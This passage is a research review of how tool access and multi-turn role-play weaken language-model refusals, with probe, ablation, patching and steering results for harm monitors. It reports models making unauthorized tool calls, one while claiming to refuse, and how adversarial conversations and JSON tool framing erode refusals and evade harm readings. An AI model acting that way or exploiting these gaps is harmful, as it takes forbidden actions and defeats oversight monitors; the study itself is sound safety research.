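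Telling a model that it is an autonomous assistant made little difference on its own. Every model refused less often once the tools were visible, and less often still when instructed to call them. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusal fell by 84.4 percentage points in total, 54.5 of them in the urged exposure condition. Across the eight models, exposure accounted for 35 to 88% of the final drop with the system prompt used in that condition and 23 to 62% with the neutral one. Refusal rates in chat are also a poor guide to refusal rates with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but their rates differed by 68 percentage points with tools.

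The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. AgentHarm requests ask for actions, and a chat model without tools can't perform them, so "I can't do that" may be an objection to the request or a statement that the model lacks the ability. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded replies that cited only missing tools, but they counted refusals that gave no reason, which made up 65.0 of the 94.1 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B's chat refusal rate. Counted the same way, the models in chat also refused 23% to 61% of the benchmark's benign requests. Some of the refusals in chat may therefore have nothing to do with harm, which would make the drop look larger than it is.

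The scoring method also changes when tools are added. Without tools, another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. With tools, software checked whether the model had called a function that the harmful task requires. This check misses harmful answers written as text. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models harmful requests together with a web address and a tool for reading it. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2%, mostly without using the tool. If the exposure conditions produced similar answers in prose, counting calls would understate how much exposure weakens refusal. The two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

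A smaller test used 250 scenarios with requests to disclose someone's private information, and kept the system prompt the same in chat and with tools. The results were similar but less consistent across models. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% in chat to 0.4% with tools, and Gemma-4-12B's fell from 56.4% to 48.4%. The change for gpt-oss-20b was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What a chat harm direction still detects

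The drop may occur because a model given tools no longer represents the request as harmful. To check this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from chat prompts and another from tool prompts. They used the hidden states at the last token before the reply, in the deepest layer they examined, and tested each direction on requests they had not used to compute it.

| Model | Chat direction on chat prompts (AUROC) | Chat direction on tool prompts (AUROC) | Tool direction on tool prompts (AUROC) | Cosine between directions |
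|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.868 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.71 |

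On tool prompts, the chat direction reached AUROCs of 0.758 to 0.913, lower than on chat prompts in every model but far above chance. In four of the eight models, it did slightly better on tool prompts than the direction computed from tool prompts.

These harm directions are read at the last token before the reply, so they might measure little more than whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that requests group at that token by whether the model is about to accept or refuse them. Rodríguez and colleagues also report that their harm directions lay close to their refusal directions, which they obtained by contrasting refused with accepted harmful requests.

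Llama-3.1-8B offers a rough check, because it refused only 9.6% of harmful requests with tools. Suppose a score reflected nothing except whether the model refuses, and the model refused no benign requests. A refused harmful request would always score above a benign one, and every other pair would tie, so the AUROC would be

$$0.096\times 1+0.904\times 0.5\approx 0.55.$$

The chat direction reached 0.809 and the tool direction 0.892. The hidden states must therefore differ between harmful and benign requests even when the model complies, although part of that difference could be a tendency to refuse that was too weak to produce a refusal.

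A monitor that still ranks requests well may need a different boundary once the model has tools. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, 81 to 100% of requests had a lower harm reading with tools than in chat, by 0.69 to 1.25 standard deviations on average. A boundary set on chat prompts would therefore miss more harmful requests when the same model had tools. The drop was not specific to harm, because adding tools shifts the whole hidden state. When Rodríguez and colleagues measured the same shift along 400 random directions, the shift along the harm direction was between the 26th and 60th percentiles.

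Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, obtained similar numbers but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each of 400 harmful agent requests into a benign one with as few changes as possible. The direction they computed from chat prompts contrasts harmful with benign requests, which makes it a harm direction, although they call it a refusal direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the direction's AUROC fell from 0.927 on chat prompts to 0.740 on agent prompts, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 0.901 to 0.786. Computing a new direction from agent prompts raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.834.

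The two teams' measurements are compatible, though Pan and colleagues describe their result as a degraded refusal signal and Rodríguez and colleagues describe theirs as harm information that survives. Both found that a direction derived from chat data loses accuracy when tools appear, and that hidden states still contain enough information to separate many harmful requests from benign ones. Pan and colleagues found a larger loss, so a monitor built only on chat data may do considerably worse on one set of tasks than on another.

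### Why a visible tool has this effect

Pan and colleagues built up the agent prompt in stages to find the cause. Adding a description of the agent's role hardly changed the AUROC of the chat direction on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding instructions for tool use lowered it to 0.891, and adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 0.740. A chat prompt padded with harmless text to about the same length still gave 0.916, so length was not the cause.

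Agents usually receive tool descriptions in JSON, a format with nested fields and data type labels. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same information as plain text, the AUROC rose to 0.885. When they kept the JSON but replaced its meaningful words with invented ones, the AUROC was only 0.776. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, which suggests that the format explains the lower AUROC more than what the tools do. One possible reason is that models learn during training to respond to JSON tool descriptions by acting.

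Pan and colleagues tested whether the format affects behaviour by changing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the change in hidden states from the plain-text version to the JSON version, then subtracted this vector while the model processed harmful agent prompts. Refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were malformed. They did not repeat the experiment with a random vector of equal size, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general. A second test changed only the input and gives stronger evidence that format matters. They asked four models to judge each AgentHarm request before acting on it, and blocked the requests each model judged unsafe. On average, the models refused 45.0% of harmful requests when the judgement used JSON descriptions and 70.6% when it used plain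 text.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which the text surrounding a request in an agent's prompt creates a general tendency to call tools, and the content of the request can then suppress it. If so, for the model to refuse, a request's harmful content has to overcome a tendency to act that doesn't exist in chat. This would also fit another result from Rodríguez and colleagues, who computed refusal directions from refused and accepted harmful requests in the urged exposure and tool action conditions. Most of the movement along these directions from chat to tool action had already happened when the tools became visible.

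### Similar information, different directions and neurons

A harm direction computed from chat prompts can work fairly well on tool prompts even when the tool prompts' own harm direction is quite different. In the eight models, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. Sampling noise cannot explain such low values, because when Rodríguez and colleagues split the requests in half and computed a direction from each half within the same setting, the similarity was 0.94 to 0.99.

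An example with invented numbers shows how a low cosine can occur with a high AUROC. If the chat harm direction is $(1,0)$, only the first number counts. On tool prompts, suppose two harmful requests give $(1.0,\,5.0)$ and $(1.2,\,4.0)$, and two benign requests give $(0,\,0.5)$ and $(0.2,\,0)$. The difference between the means is $(1.0,\,4.25)$, which is mostly in the second number, so its cosine with the chat direction is only 0.23. But both harmful requests have a larger first number than both benign ones, so the chat direction gives an AUROC of 1. A high AUROC therefore shows that some of the harm information remains on the chat direction, but most of it may lie elsewhere.

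The two settings also differ in the neurons that produce the harm reading. Each neuron in an MLP has an activation $a_j$, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector $o_j$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Its contribution to the contrast between harmful and benign requests along a direction $\hat r$ is

$$\Delta s_j=\big(\bar a_j^{\,\text{harm}}-\bar a_j^{\,\text{benign}}\big)\,(o_j\cdot\hat r),$$

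where the bars denote averages over requests. Rodríguez and colleagues computed this for the neurons in four consecutive late layers, once on chat prompts and once on tool prompts, with the same direction for both. They then compared how the neurons ranked. Within one setting, two halves of the requests gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 in every model except gpt-oss-20b. Between chat and tools the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45.

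Rodríguez and colleagues used an ablation to test whether these differences matter to the computation. They ranked all the neurons by the size of their contribution with tools minus the size of their contribution in chat. For example, a neuron that contributes 5 with tools and 1 in chat would score 4, and one that contributes 2 with tools and 6 in chat would score −4. They took equal numbers of neurons from the two ends of the ranking to form a tool-selective set and a chat-selective set. They then fixed the activations of each set at their average for benign requests, and measured how far the final-layer harm reading fell on harmful requests they had not used to choose the neurons.

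They included two comparisons. In the first, they ablated chat-selective neurons on tool prompts and tool-selective neurons on chat prompts. In the second, they ablated a random set of neurons from the same layers with a similar total contribution, to check whether removing any strong neurons would have the same effect.

In all seven models with an ordinary architecture, when sets had 800 or more neurons, tool-selective neurons mattered more than chat-selective ones on tool prompts, as expected. The reverse held on chat prompts, and both sets mattered more than the random set. With 8,000 neurons, the average advantage over the swapped set was 0.31 to 1.58 standard deviations on tool prompts and 0.73 to 2.48 on chat prompts. Qwen3-8B had the weakest result, with both advantages present for only half of the requests.

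This is good evidence that the model uses partly different neurons in the two settings. However, the selection favours neurons that contribute more in one setting, so they should have some advantage there even on new requests. The experiment also measured the harm reading, not refusal, so it does not show that these neurons determine whether the model calls a tool. A similar test on attention heads found no consistent separation.

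The eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, did not fit the pattern. Ablating its chat-selective neurons lowered the chat harm reading less than ablating random neurons did. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. This routing gives information other paths through the network, and a method designed for ordinary models does not account for them.

### From a harm reading to a refusal

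If the hidden states still mark a request as harmful, refusals could drop because the model acts differently on the same harm reading. Rodríguez and colleagues compared how often each model refused requests with the same harm reading in chat and with tools. They defined the refusal threshold as the harm reading at which the model refuses half the time.

The lower harm readings on tool prompts complicate the comparison. In an invented example, three requests each have a harm reading one point lower with tools than in chat. The threshold is 0.5 for chat and 4 for tools.

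| Request | Reading in chat | Reading with tools | Result in chat | With tools, if the threshold stayed at 0.5 | With tools, at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| B | 4 | 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| C | 6 | 5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The one-point fall is too small to change any of the results. The model complies with A and B when it has tools only because the threshold is higher there. At a reading of 3, it would refuse in chat but comply with tools.

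A uniform drop in readings when tools are added cannot explain why the tool threshold is higher. Adding the missing point back to the tool readings would make them equal to the chat readings, but it would also raise the tool threshold from 4 to 5, which widens the gap between the two thresholds.

In the real data, the tool threshold was higher than the chat threshold in all eight models. With tools, refusal rose sharply from rare to common at a certain harm reading. In chat, refusal rates were high at almost every reading. The gap between chat and tools was widest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, and it narrowed among the requests with the highest readings. It narrowed least for Llama-3.1-8B, because that model rarely refused with tools at any harm reading.

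The chat threshold is poorly measured, however. Five models refused nearly all the harmful requests in chat, so their thresholds lay below the reading of every harmful request, and the data show only that these thresholds are low, not where they are. The sharp step with tools may also come partly from the overlap between the harm and refusal directions, since a reading that partly reflects the coming refusal will predict it well. And two requests with equal harm readings can differ in every other respect, including how strongly the context favours a tool call. "Threshold" usefully describes the pattern, but it doesn't identify a component that compares harm with a fixed limit.

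Nawal and colleagues tested more directly how refusing in words relates to deciding to call a tool. In their experiments, models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful calls. With the tool removed, the researchers computed a refusal direction by contrasting safety refusals with compliant replies. They then steered along it at the token where the model decides whether to call. Compared with steering along random directions, this changed the rate of calls in four of seven models, and the size and sign of the effect varied. Training models to refuse in plain text also reduced harmful calls in three cases where the model still used tools for benign requests, but some harmful calls remained. The two decisions are evidently connected, but so loosely that a written refusal is a poor guide to whether the model will act. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) restores a weakened refusal signal during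 tool use.

Where a model refused both in chat and with tools, its refusal with tools was also easier to disrupt.

For a monitor, the raised threshold is a reason to read harm instead of refusal, with a boundary set on prompts that contain tools.

### Readings at the first decision

All these internal readings were taken just before the model's first output. Rodríguez and colleagues also studied later behaviour, comparing how often models refused the full set of AgentHarm requests after one exchange and in complete tasks, where the model received tool results and continued until it stopped. The refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, and neither setting consistently produced more refusals. Llama-3.1-8B showed a much larger difference, refusing 7.5% of requests after one exchange and ending 31.6% of complete tasks with a refusal. The prompts and tool descriptions also differed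 between the two evaluations, so the differences cannot be attributed to the extra steps alone.

Similar refusal rates don't imply similar hidden states. A model could refuse equally often at the first and fifth step while its harm reading fell, rose or came to represent something else. The team took no readings after a tool result, so the study doesn't show whether a risk score would reflect the original request, the latest message or both. They also switched off reasoning modes where they could. When a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, that reasoning may identify the harm or justify continuing, and a reading taken before the first word would not capture either.

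These requests are also harmful from the start, unlike the backup task, where the malicious commands arrive in a download. Some agents use tools unsafely even when the context contains no harmful content. For such tasks, the readings have to come from later steps.

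## Restoring a weakened refusal signal in tool use

If a model with tools makes harmful calls because its harm reading is lower than in chat, raising the reading to its chat value should stop those calls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues tried this in *Behavior Beyond Text* on five models: Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, Command R 7B and Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts from 768 requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has three matched versions: a chat prompt without tools, a prompt with five tools for the domain, and a prompt with the same tools and added pressure, such as a jailbreak-style framing. Half of the requests (384) are harmful. Twenty fixed rules, five per domain, check the name and arguments of every tool call.

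In one healthcare case, the user asked Gemma to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without submitting an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do this without authorization, but the same output contained a call for the record of patient 12345, a number the user never gave, with the option for protected health information switched on. Switching on that option breaks one of the rules, so the call counts as unsafe. The rules wrongly flagged only 1.4 to 3.4% of benign runs with tools.

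### Refused in chat, unsafe with tools

The main measure is conditioned divergence. Let $R$ be the set of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat. Conditioned divergence is the share of them that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools:

$$D=\frac{\big|\{t\in R:\ \text{the run with tools makes an unsafe call}\}\big|}{|R|}.$$

Qwen refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so $D=150/289\approx 0.519$. The measure leaves out requests that Qwen did not refuse in chat.

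| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary tool prompt | Divergence, tool prompt with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 0.287 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 0.132 | 0.107 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 0.098 | 0.098 |

A model's refusal in chat still partly predicts what it will do with tools. The published rates imply that Llama made an unsafe call for about 23% of the requests it had refused in chat and about 48% of those it had accepted. The figures for Qwen are 52% and 62%.

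A model may show low divergence because it uses tools less often in general, rather than because it is cautious. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped every model, though unevenly. Divergence fell from 0.25 to 0.03 in Gemma and from 0.63 to 0.39 in Qwen.

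### A lower reading predicts an unsafe call

Gupta and colleagues computed a direction from the models' activations on harmful and benign chat prompts, at the last token before the reply. They call it a refusal direction, but it is a harm direction because it contrasts harmful requests with benign ones.

On 96 matched pairs of harmful prompts, the projection on this direction was lower with tools in four of the five models and showed no detectable change in Llama. The drops were small compared with the gap between harmful and benign chat prompts, about a fifth of that gap in Mistral and a sixth in Gemma, so the projection for a harmful prompt with tools was still much closer to that of a harmful chat prompt than a benign one.

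In all five models, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86. The highest, 0.864, was for Llama, where tools had not lowered the average projection. The differences between prompts that make the projection predictive in Llama must therefore have another cause. The system prompt is one possible cause, since safety reminders reduced unsafe calls and may also raise the projection. A text-only monitor could detect those reminders directly, so the AUROC alone does not show that the hidden states predict unsafe calls better than the prompt does.

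### Putting the chat value back

The patching test replaces only the component of the hidden state along the harm direction:

1. Run the harmful request as a chat prompt and record its projection $p$ at the chosen layer.
2. Run the matched prompt with tools and take its hidden state $h$ at the same layer.
3. Replace the projection of $h$ with the chat value: $h'=h+(p-h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$.
4. Let the model continue from $h'$, and check any tool call against the rules.

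Qwen made unsafe tool calls on about 150 of 300 harmful prompts. Patching prevented about 36 of these unsafe calls, leaving about 114. In roughly 22 of the 36 cases the model made no call, and in the other 14 it made a safe one.

| Model | Prompts with an unsafe call before patching | Unsafe calls reverted | Reverted: no call made | Reverted: safe call made | Unsafe share of calls still made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
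| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 12% | 34% | 29% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 90% | 87% | 3% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 13% | 9% | 3% | 96% |

Restoring the reading left most unsafe calls in place in four models, and when it stopped a call, the model usually made no call at all. The percentages in the last column look worse than they are because they seem to cover only the prompts that had produced an unsafe call before patching (for Qwen, 114 of 128), which makes the starting point 100%. If so, Gemma's 80% would mean that about four in five of its unsafe calls remained.

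Two of the weak results are also less surprising because the patch had little to restore. In Llama, the reading had not fallen on average, so the 13% is little evidence of whether a weakened signal causes unsafe calls. In Mistral, the patch had to add back only a fifth of the gap between harmful and benign prompts.

The successes are also hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues did not test patches of the same size along random directions. Some of the reverted calls may therefore reflect a general disturbance to the model. This matters most for Gemma, where 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared and nearly all of those cases ended with no call. Patching benign prompts in the same way would have shown whether Gemma also stopped making harmless calls.

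### Removing the direction and adding more of it

Removing the harm direction raised Command R's unsafe calls from 12% to 18% of harmful prompts, as expected if the direction suppresses such calls. Mistral's rate barely changed. The rate fell from 45% to 36% in Llama and from 46% to 23.5% in Qwen, mostly because both models made fewer calls of any kind. Gemma's output broke down. Restoring the reading also reduced Qwen's unsafe calls, which would be odd if the direction simply suppressed them.

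Ablation may increase refusal partly because it sets the projection to zero. If harmful prompts have a projection of −10 and benign ones −50, zero indicates harm more strongly than either. For refusals in chat, Gupta and colleagues accounted for this by first removing the average activation from the direction, which should put zero near the middle of the projections. Ablation still raised Qwen's refusal of harmful chat prompts from 78% to 95% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. In Command R, ablating the original direction lowered refusal from 68% to 33%.

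Ablating a random direction changed these refusal rates by at most two percentage points, so the harm direction has a real effect on refusal, though in two models the effect is the opposite of what was expected. But random directions are a weak baseline. In Llama, ablating the harm direction lowered refusal from 69% to 62%, whereas ablating the direction of the average activation, which is computed without contrasting harmful and benign requests, lowered it to 34%.

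The table gives rates before and after steering along the harm direction in prompts with tools, at strengths where the text stayed mostly coherent. Strengths are not comparable between models because their activations differ in size.

| Model and strength | Harmful prompts with an unsafe call | Unsafe share of calls on harmful prompts | Benign prompts with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 450 | 54% → 24% | 88% → 76% | 66% → 48% |
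| Mistral-7B, 5 | 27% → 17% | 70% → 56% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral-7B, 11 | 27% → 1% | 70% → 25% | 51% → 5% |
| Command R 7B, 49 | 12% → 4% | 96% → 88% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 12,162 | 12% → 4% | 77% → 78% | 39% → 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 9 | 52% → 36% | 67% → 73% | 93% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 20 | 52% → 2% | 67% → 80% | 93% → 12% |

No steering strength removed nearly all unsafe calls without also ruining benign tool use or the text. Qwen's unsafe calls fell to 3% only at a strength where half of its outputs were degenerate. The most encouraging result came from gentle steering of Mistral, where unsafe calls fell by more than a third, benign tool use held steady, and the remaining calls were somewhat safer. Command R also kept most of its benign calls, but its refusals of benign requests rose from 3% to 18%.

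Llama's results need extra caution. Before any intervention, Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful prompts in the main evaluation, 45% in the ablation test, 52% in the steering test and 61% in the patching test. These differences are too large to come from random selection of prompts, so the tests probably differ in some other way.

### Whether the model acts

A harmful tool call depends on whether the model calls a tool and on what it puts in the call. The harm reading predicts the outcome, but changing it mostly affected whether the model made a call. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly controls whether the model acts and has much less influence on how safely it acts. Mistral is a partial exception, but more than half of its calls after gentle steering were still unsafe.

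A vector unrelated to harm can also control whether a model calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* uses pairs of harmless coding requests that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. The tool-call vector is the average difference between the hidden states for the two requests, taken at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting this vector on new "write" requests stopped every call, and adding it on new "discuss" requests caused a call every time.

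Gong, Han and colleagues then used the same vector inside longer tasks, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens that included earlier messages and tool calls. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it caused a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of equal length stopped 1.5% of the calls and caused none. This is good evidence that a direction found with single prompts can still control behaviour many messages later, although more weakly. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) likewise raised the rate of tool calls, and the models still mostly chose the tool that suited the task.

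If the harm direction overlaps with a vector of this kind, pushing activations along it would suppress benign and harmful calls together, which is roughly what happened in Gemma and Llama. Measuring the cosine between the two vectors in one model would be a simple first check. The overlap may matter little for monitoring, since an operator can use the reading to hold a call for human review without changing the activations.

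### An apparent conflict over the drop

Gupta and colleagues describe a refusal signal that tools suppress, while Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shift activations no more along the harm direction than along random ones. Both teams saw the reading fall in most of their models, but they disagree about what the fall means, largely because they tested it against different alternatives.

Gupta and colleagues asked whether the average drop differs from zero. For $n$ matched pairs, the test statistic is

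$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean drop and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the drops. With 96 pairs, Qwen's $t$ of 5.6 means a drop of about 0.57 standard deviations. Rodríguez and colleagues asked whether the shift along the harm direction is unusual, and in their models the median random direction shifted by 0.94 to 1.57 standard deviations. The two teams scale by slightly different standard deviations, so the comparison is rough. But a shift of one standard deviation over 96 pairs gives a $t$ of 9.8, so most random directions could have passed the first test easily.

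The drop is therefore real, but nothing yet shows that tools affect the harm signal specifically. Testing this would require comparing the drop with changes along random directions in the same models and with the drop on benign requests. If scores fell as much on benign requests as on harmful ones, tools would have lowered scores overall without narrowing the gap between the two.

The different names also cause confusion. Gupta and colleagues' direction contrasts harmful with benign requests, so their result does not show that harm information survives while a separate refusal signal weakens. They computed a second direction from refused and accepted harmful requests, but used it only as a check. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction was 0.69 to 0.86. They could compute it because their models accepted enough harmful requests in chat, whereas six of Rodríguez and colleagues' eight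 models refused almost all of them. Repeating the patching experiment along the refused-minus-accepted direction would test refusal more directly.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts behind the harm direction used to measure the drop | Chat only | Chat and tools together |
| Layer | 81 to 84% of the way through the model | Deepest layer examined |
| Control for the size of the drop | None | 400 random directions |
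| Request text in the two settings | Reworded | Same request, different instruction after it |

Llama-3.1-70B is the only model in both studies, and their measurements of it differ. Gupta and colleagues found no drop in the reading with tools, while Rodríguez and colleagues found a drop for at least 81% of requests. The choice of prompts used to compute the direction may explain the difference. Both teams found that the chat and tool harm directions in this model are far apart, with cosines of 0.21 and 0.26, so the reading along a direction computed from both settings can fall while the reading along one computed from chat alone does not change.

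### The chosen direction and prompts

The weak patching results may also owe something to a poor choice of direction. Arditi and colleagues accept a direction only if ablating it hardly changes the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. They measure the change by the KL divergence between next-token probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$) ablation,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

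which is zero when nothing changes, and they require a value below 0.1. Only Command R's direction passes, at 0.04. The values are 0.25 for Mistral, 0.28 for Llama, 1.59 for Qwen and 11.34 for Gemma. In Mistral and Gemma, no candidate layer passes.

Arditi and colleagues also exclude the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there may control only the words that open a refusal, such as "I" or "As". All five of the layers Gupta and colleagues used lie in that last fifth. They picked the layer where the average harmful and benign activations were farthest apart, which tends to favour late layers because activations usually grow with depth. They used layer 67 for their Llama model, while Arditi and colleagues' procedure chose layer 25 of 80 for Llama-3 70B, a close relative. A direction from an earlier layer, or several directions at once, might recover more of the unsafe calls.

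The prompts also limit the causal claim. The chat versions never mention tools, while the tool versions ask for particular ones by name, so any difference between them may come from the tools or from the wording. Cartagena and Teixeira, whose forbidden-action rules were the model for these prompts, addressed this by including prompts that state a goal without naming a tool, such as gathering everything on the patients in a trial.

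Cartagena and Teixeira also let their models receive tool results and continue for up to ten turns. Gupta and colleagues scored the calls without executing them, so Gemma's call with the invented patient number never queried a real database, and no model had to handle a returned record.

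## Gradual safety failures in conversations without tools

A conversation without tools is an intermediate case between a single prompt and an agent. The context grows with every turn and includes the model's earlier replies, but no software acts on the model's output and no tool results come back. If a risk reading changes during such a conversation, researchers have fewer explanations to rule out than they would with an agent.

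*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that almost all of the models' replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh turn when an adversarial user persisted. The decline continued in conversations that ran to 101 turns. An adversarial user's messages also change from turn to turn, so we can't tell from the falling share of safe replies alone whether the history or the latest message is responsible.

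### Dialogue history as an operator

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, published at ICML 2026, argues that the history is responsible. It introduces STAR, a framework that puts a model through adversarial role-play conversations and tracks when its refusals give way. If $p_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ the reply and $H_t$ the history, then

$$r_t=M(H_{t-1},\,p_t),\qquad H_t=H_{t-1}\cup\{(p_t,r_t)\}.$$

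The paper adds an unobserved internal state $z_t$ and a boundary between states that lead to refusal and states that lead to compliance. Each exchange added to the history moves the model from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$, so the history acts as an operator on the state. The experiments change only the text of the history, and $z_t$ is used only to interpret the results.

STAR tested five models on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4o scoring each reply from 1 to 5. A conversation counted as a failure if any reply within seven turns scored 5. Failure rates were 94.5% for GPT-4o, 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.0% for Llama-3-8B and 85.5% for Llama-3-70B. All five models are older, so these rates may not hold for current ones. STAR examined hidden states only in Llama-3-8B.

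The accumulated history makes these conversations more effective, but most of the failures don't seem to depend on it. On a second set of 100 requests, Llama-3-8B failed on 94.0%. Removing the history, so that the model saw each message alone, lowered the failure rate by 25.5%, to around 70%. Removing any other component lowered it less.

### One large drop and two small ones

For the internal measurements, the team used Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which contrasts harmful with harmless instructions. When Llama-3-8B received a harmful request directly, the projection on this direction peaked around layer 12 of 32. In STAR's conversations it was lower throughout the network. The paper gives exact values for the final layer:

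| Point of measurement | Projection on the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| Turn 2 | 0.08 |
| Turn 3 | −0.0081 |

Each value is lower than the one before, which fits the paper's description of a monotonic decay, but 94% of the total fall comes with the first turn. At that point the request is worded more softly and framed with a role, but there is hardly any conversation history, so a single rewritten prompt might produce most of the drop. The later changes add up to only 0.14, and the paper doesn't report how much the values vary between conversations. The final layer is also a poor place to look for a steady change, since it lies in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues exclude when choosing a direction.

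Results from two earlier multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, weaken the evidence linking the refusal projection to the outcome. Both attacks left the projection clearly positive even in their strongest conversations, yet X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, almost as often as STAR. A model can evidently comply while its refusal projection is still well above zero.

The paper notes that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also have low refusal projections, so a monitor with a single threshold would not be enough. It suggests watching for a falling projection together with a growing influence of the assigned role, and claims that benign conversations lack this combination. But the internal results it reports compare attacks with one another and with direct requests, not with harmless conversations of the same length, so there is no way to subtract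 any drift that also occurs in harmless conversations.

### Abrupt changes under an assigned role

STAR also plots the final-layer hidden states with t-SNE, a method that reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. The plot shows one long jump from the refusal region to the compliance region, followed by short steps within the compliance region. t-SNE distorts distances, so the lengths are weak evidence by themselves, but the pattern agrees with the projections. STAR concludes that a safety failure doesn't require gradual erosion, which fits its data better than the description of steady decay.

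The paper attributes the jump to the role, and in particular to named characters, citing sharp peaks at the tokens of a character's name. It describes the quantity that peaks as the cosine similarity between the prompt's embeddings and the representations of generated tokens in one place, and as the estimated mutual information between hidden states and whether the model eventually complied in another. A high cosine means that two vectors point the same way, whereas high mutual information means that the hidden states predict the outcome, and neither implies the other. Names might also stand out in a harmless story. Removing the role lowered STAR's failure rate by 17.8%, and this behavioural result is better evidence that roles matter.

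Lu and colleagues tested the effect of roles more cleanly, using their measure of distance from the assistant persona. They wrote 2,750 opening turns, each combining a role with an unrelated question, and followed each one with the same 440 harmful questions. The distance measured in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate between opening turns.

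This design holds the final messages constant, varies the history and takes an internal reading before the harmful question arrives. However, the reading measures distance from the assistant persona, which leaves out some of the information in the text of the role. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

### Holding the final message constant

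In STAR's internal measurements, the user's message changes at every turn, so the projections can't separate the effect of history from that of new wording. A separate experiment keeps the final query fixed while changing what came before, but it measures only compliance. Shuffling the earlier scenes or cutting each one to 30% or 50% of its length reduced compliance. Inserting a refusal into the history also reduced it, most strongly when the refusal came late or replaced the first scene.

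These results show that history affects behaviour, but they don't fit well with the idea that its effect simply accumulates. Keeping only the last scene produced more compliance than keeping the last two. The team suggests that intermediate scenes become noise once the opening that explains them is gone. Shuffling the scenes also makes the story less coherent, which may make the answer less useful for reasons unrelated to safety.

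In a small test, *ALTSTEER* (2026) kept the harmful requests fixed and put one harmless exchange on the same topic before each. Its refusal-based detector, which read the model's internal state at the final token of the whole context, fired on 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% when the requests stood alone. One harmless exchange is thus not enough to hide a plainly harmful request from this kind of detector, though a long conversation might have a larger effect.

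### The same reply after more turns

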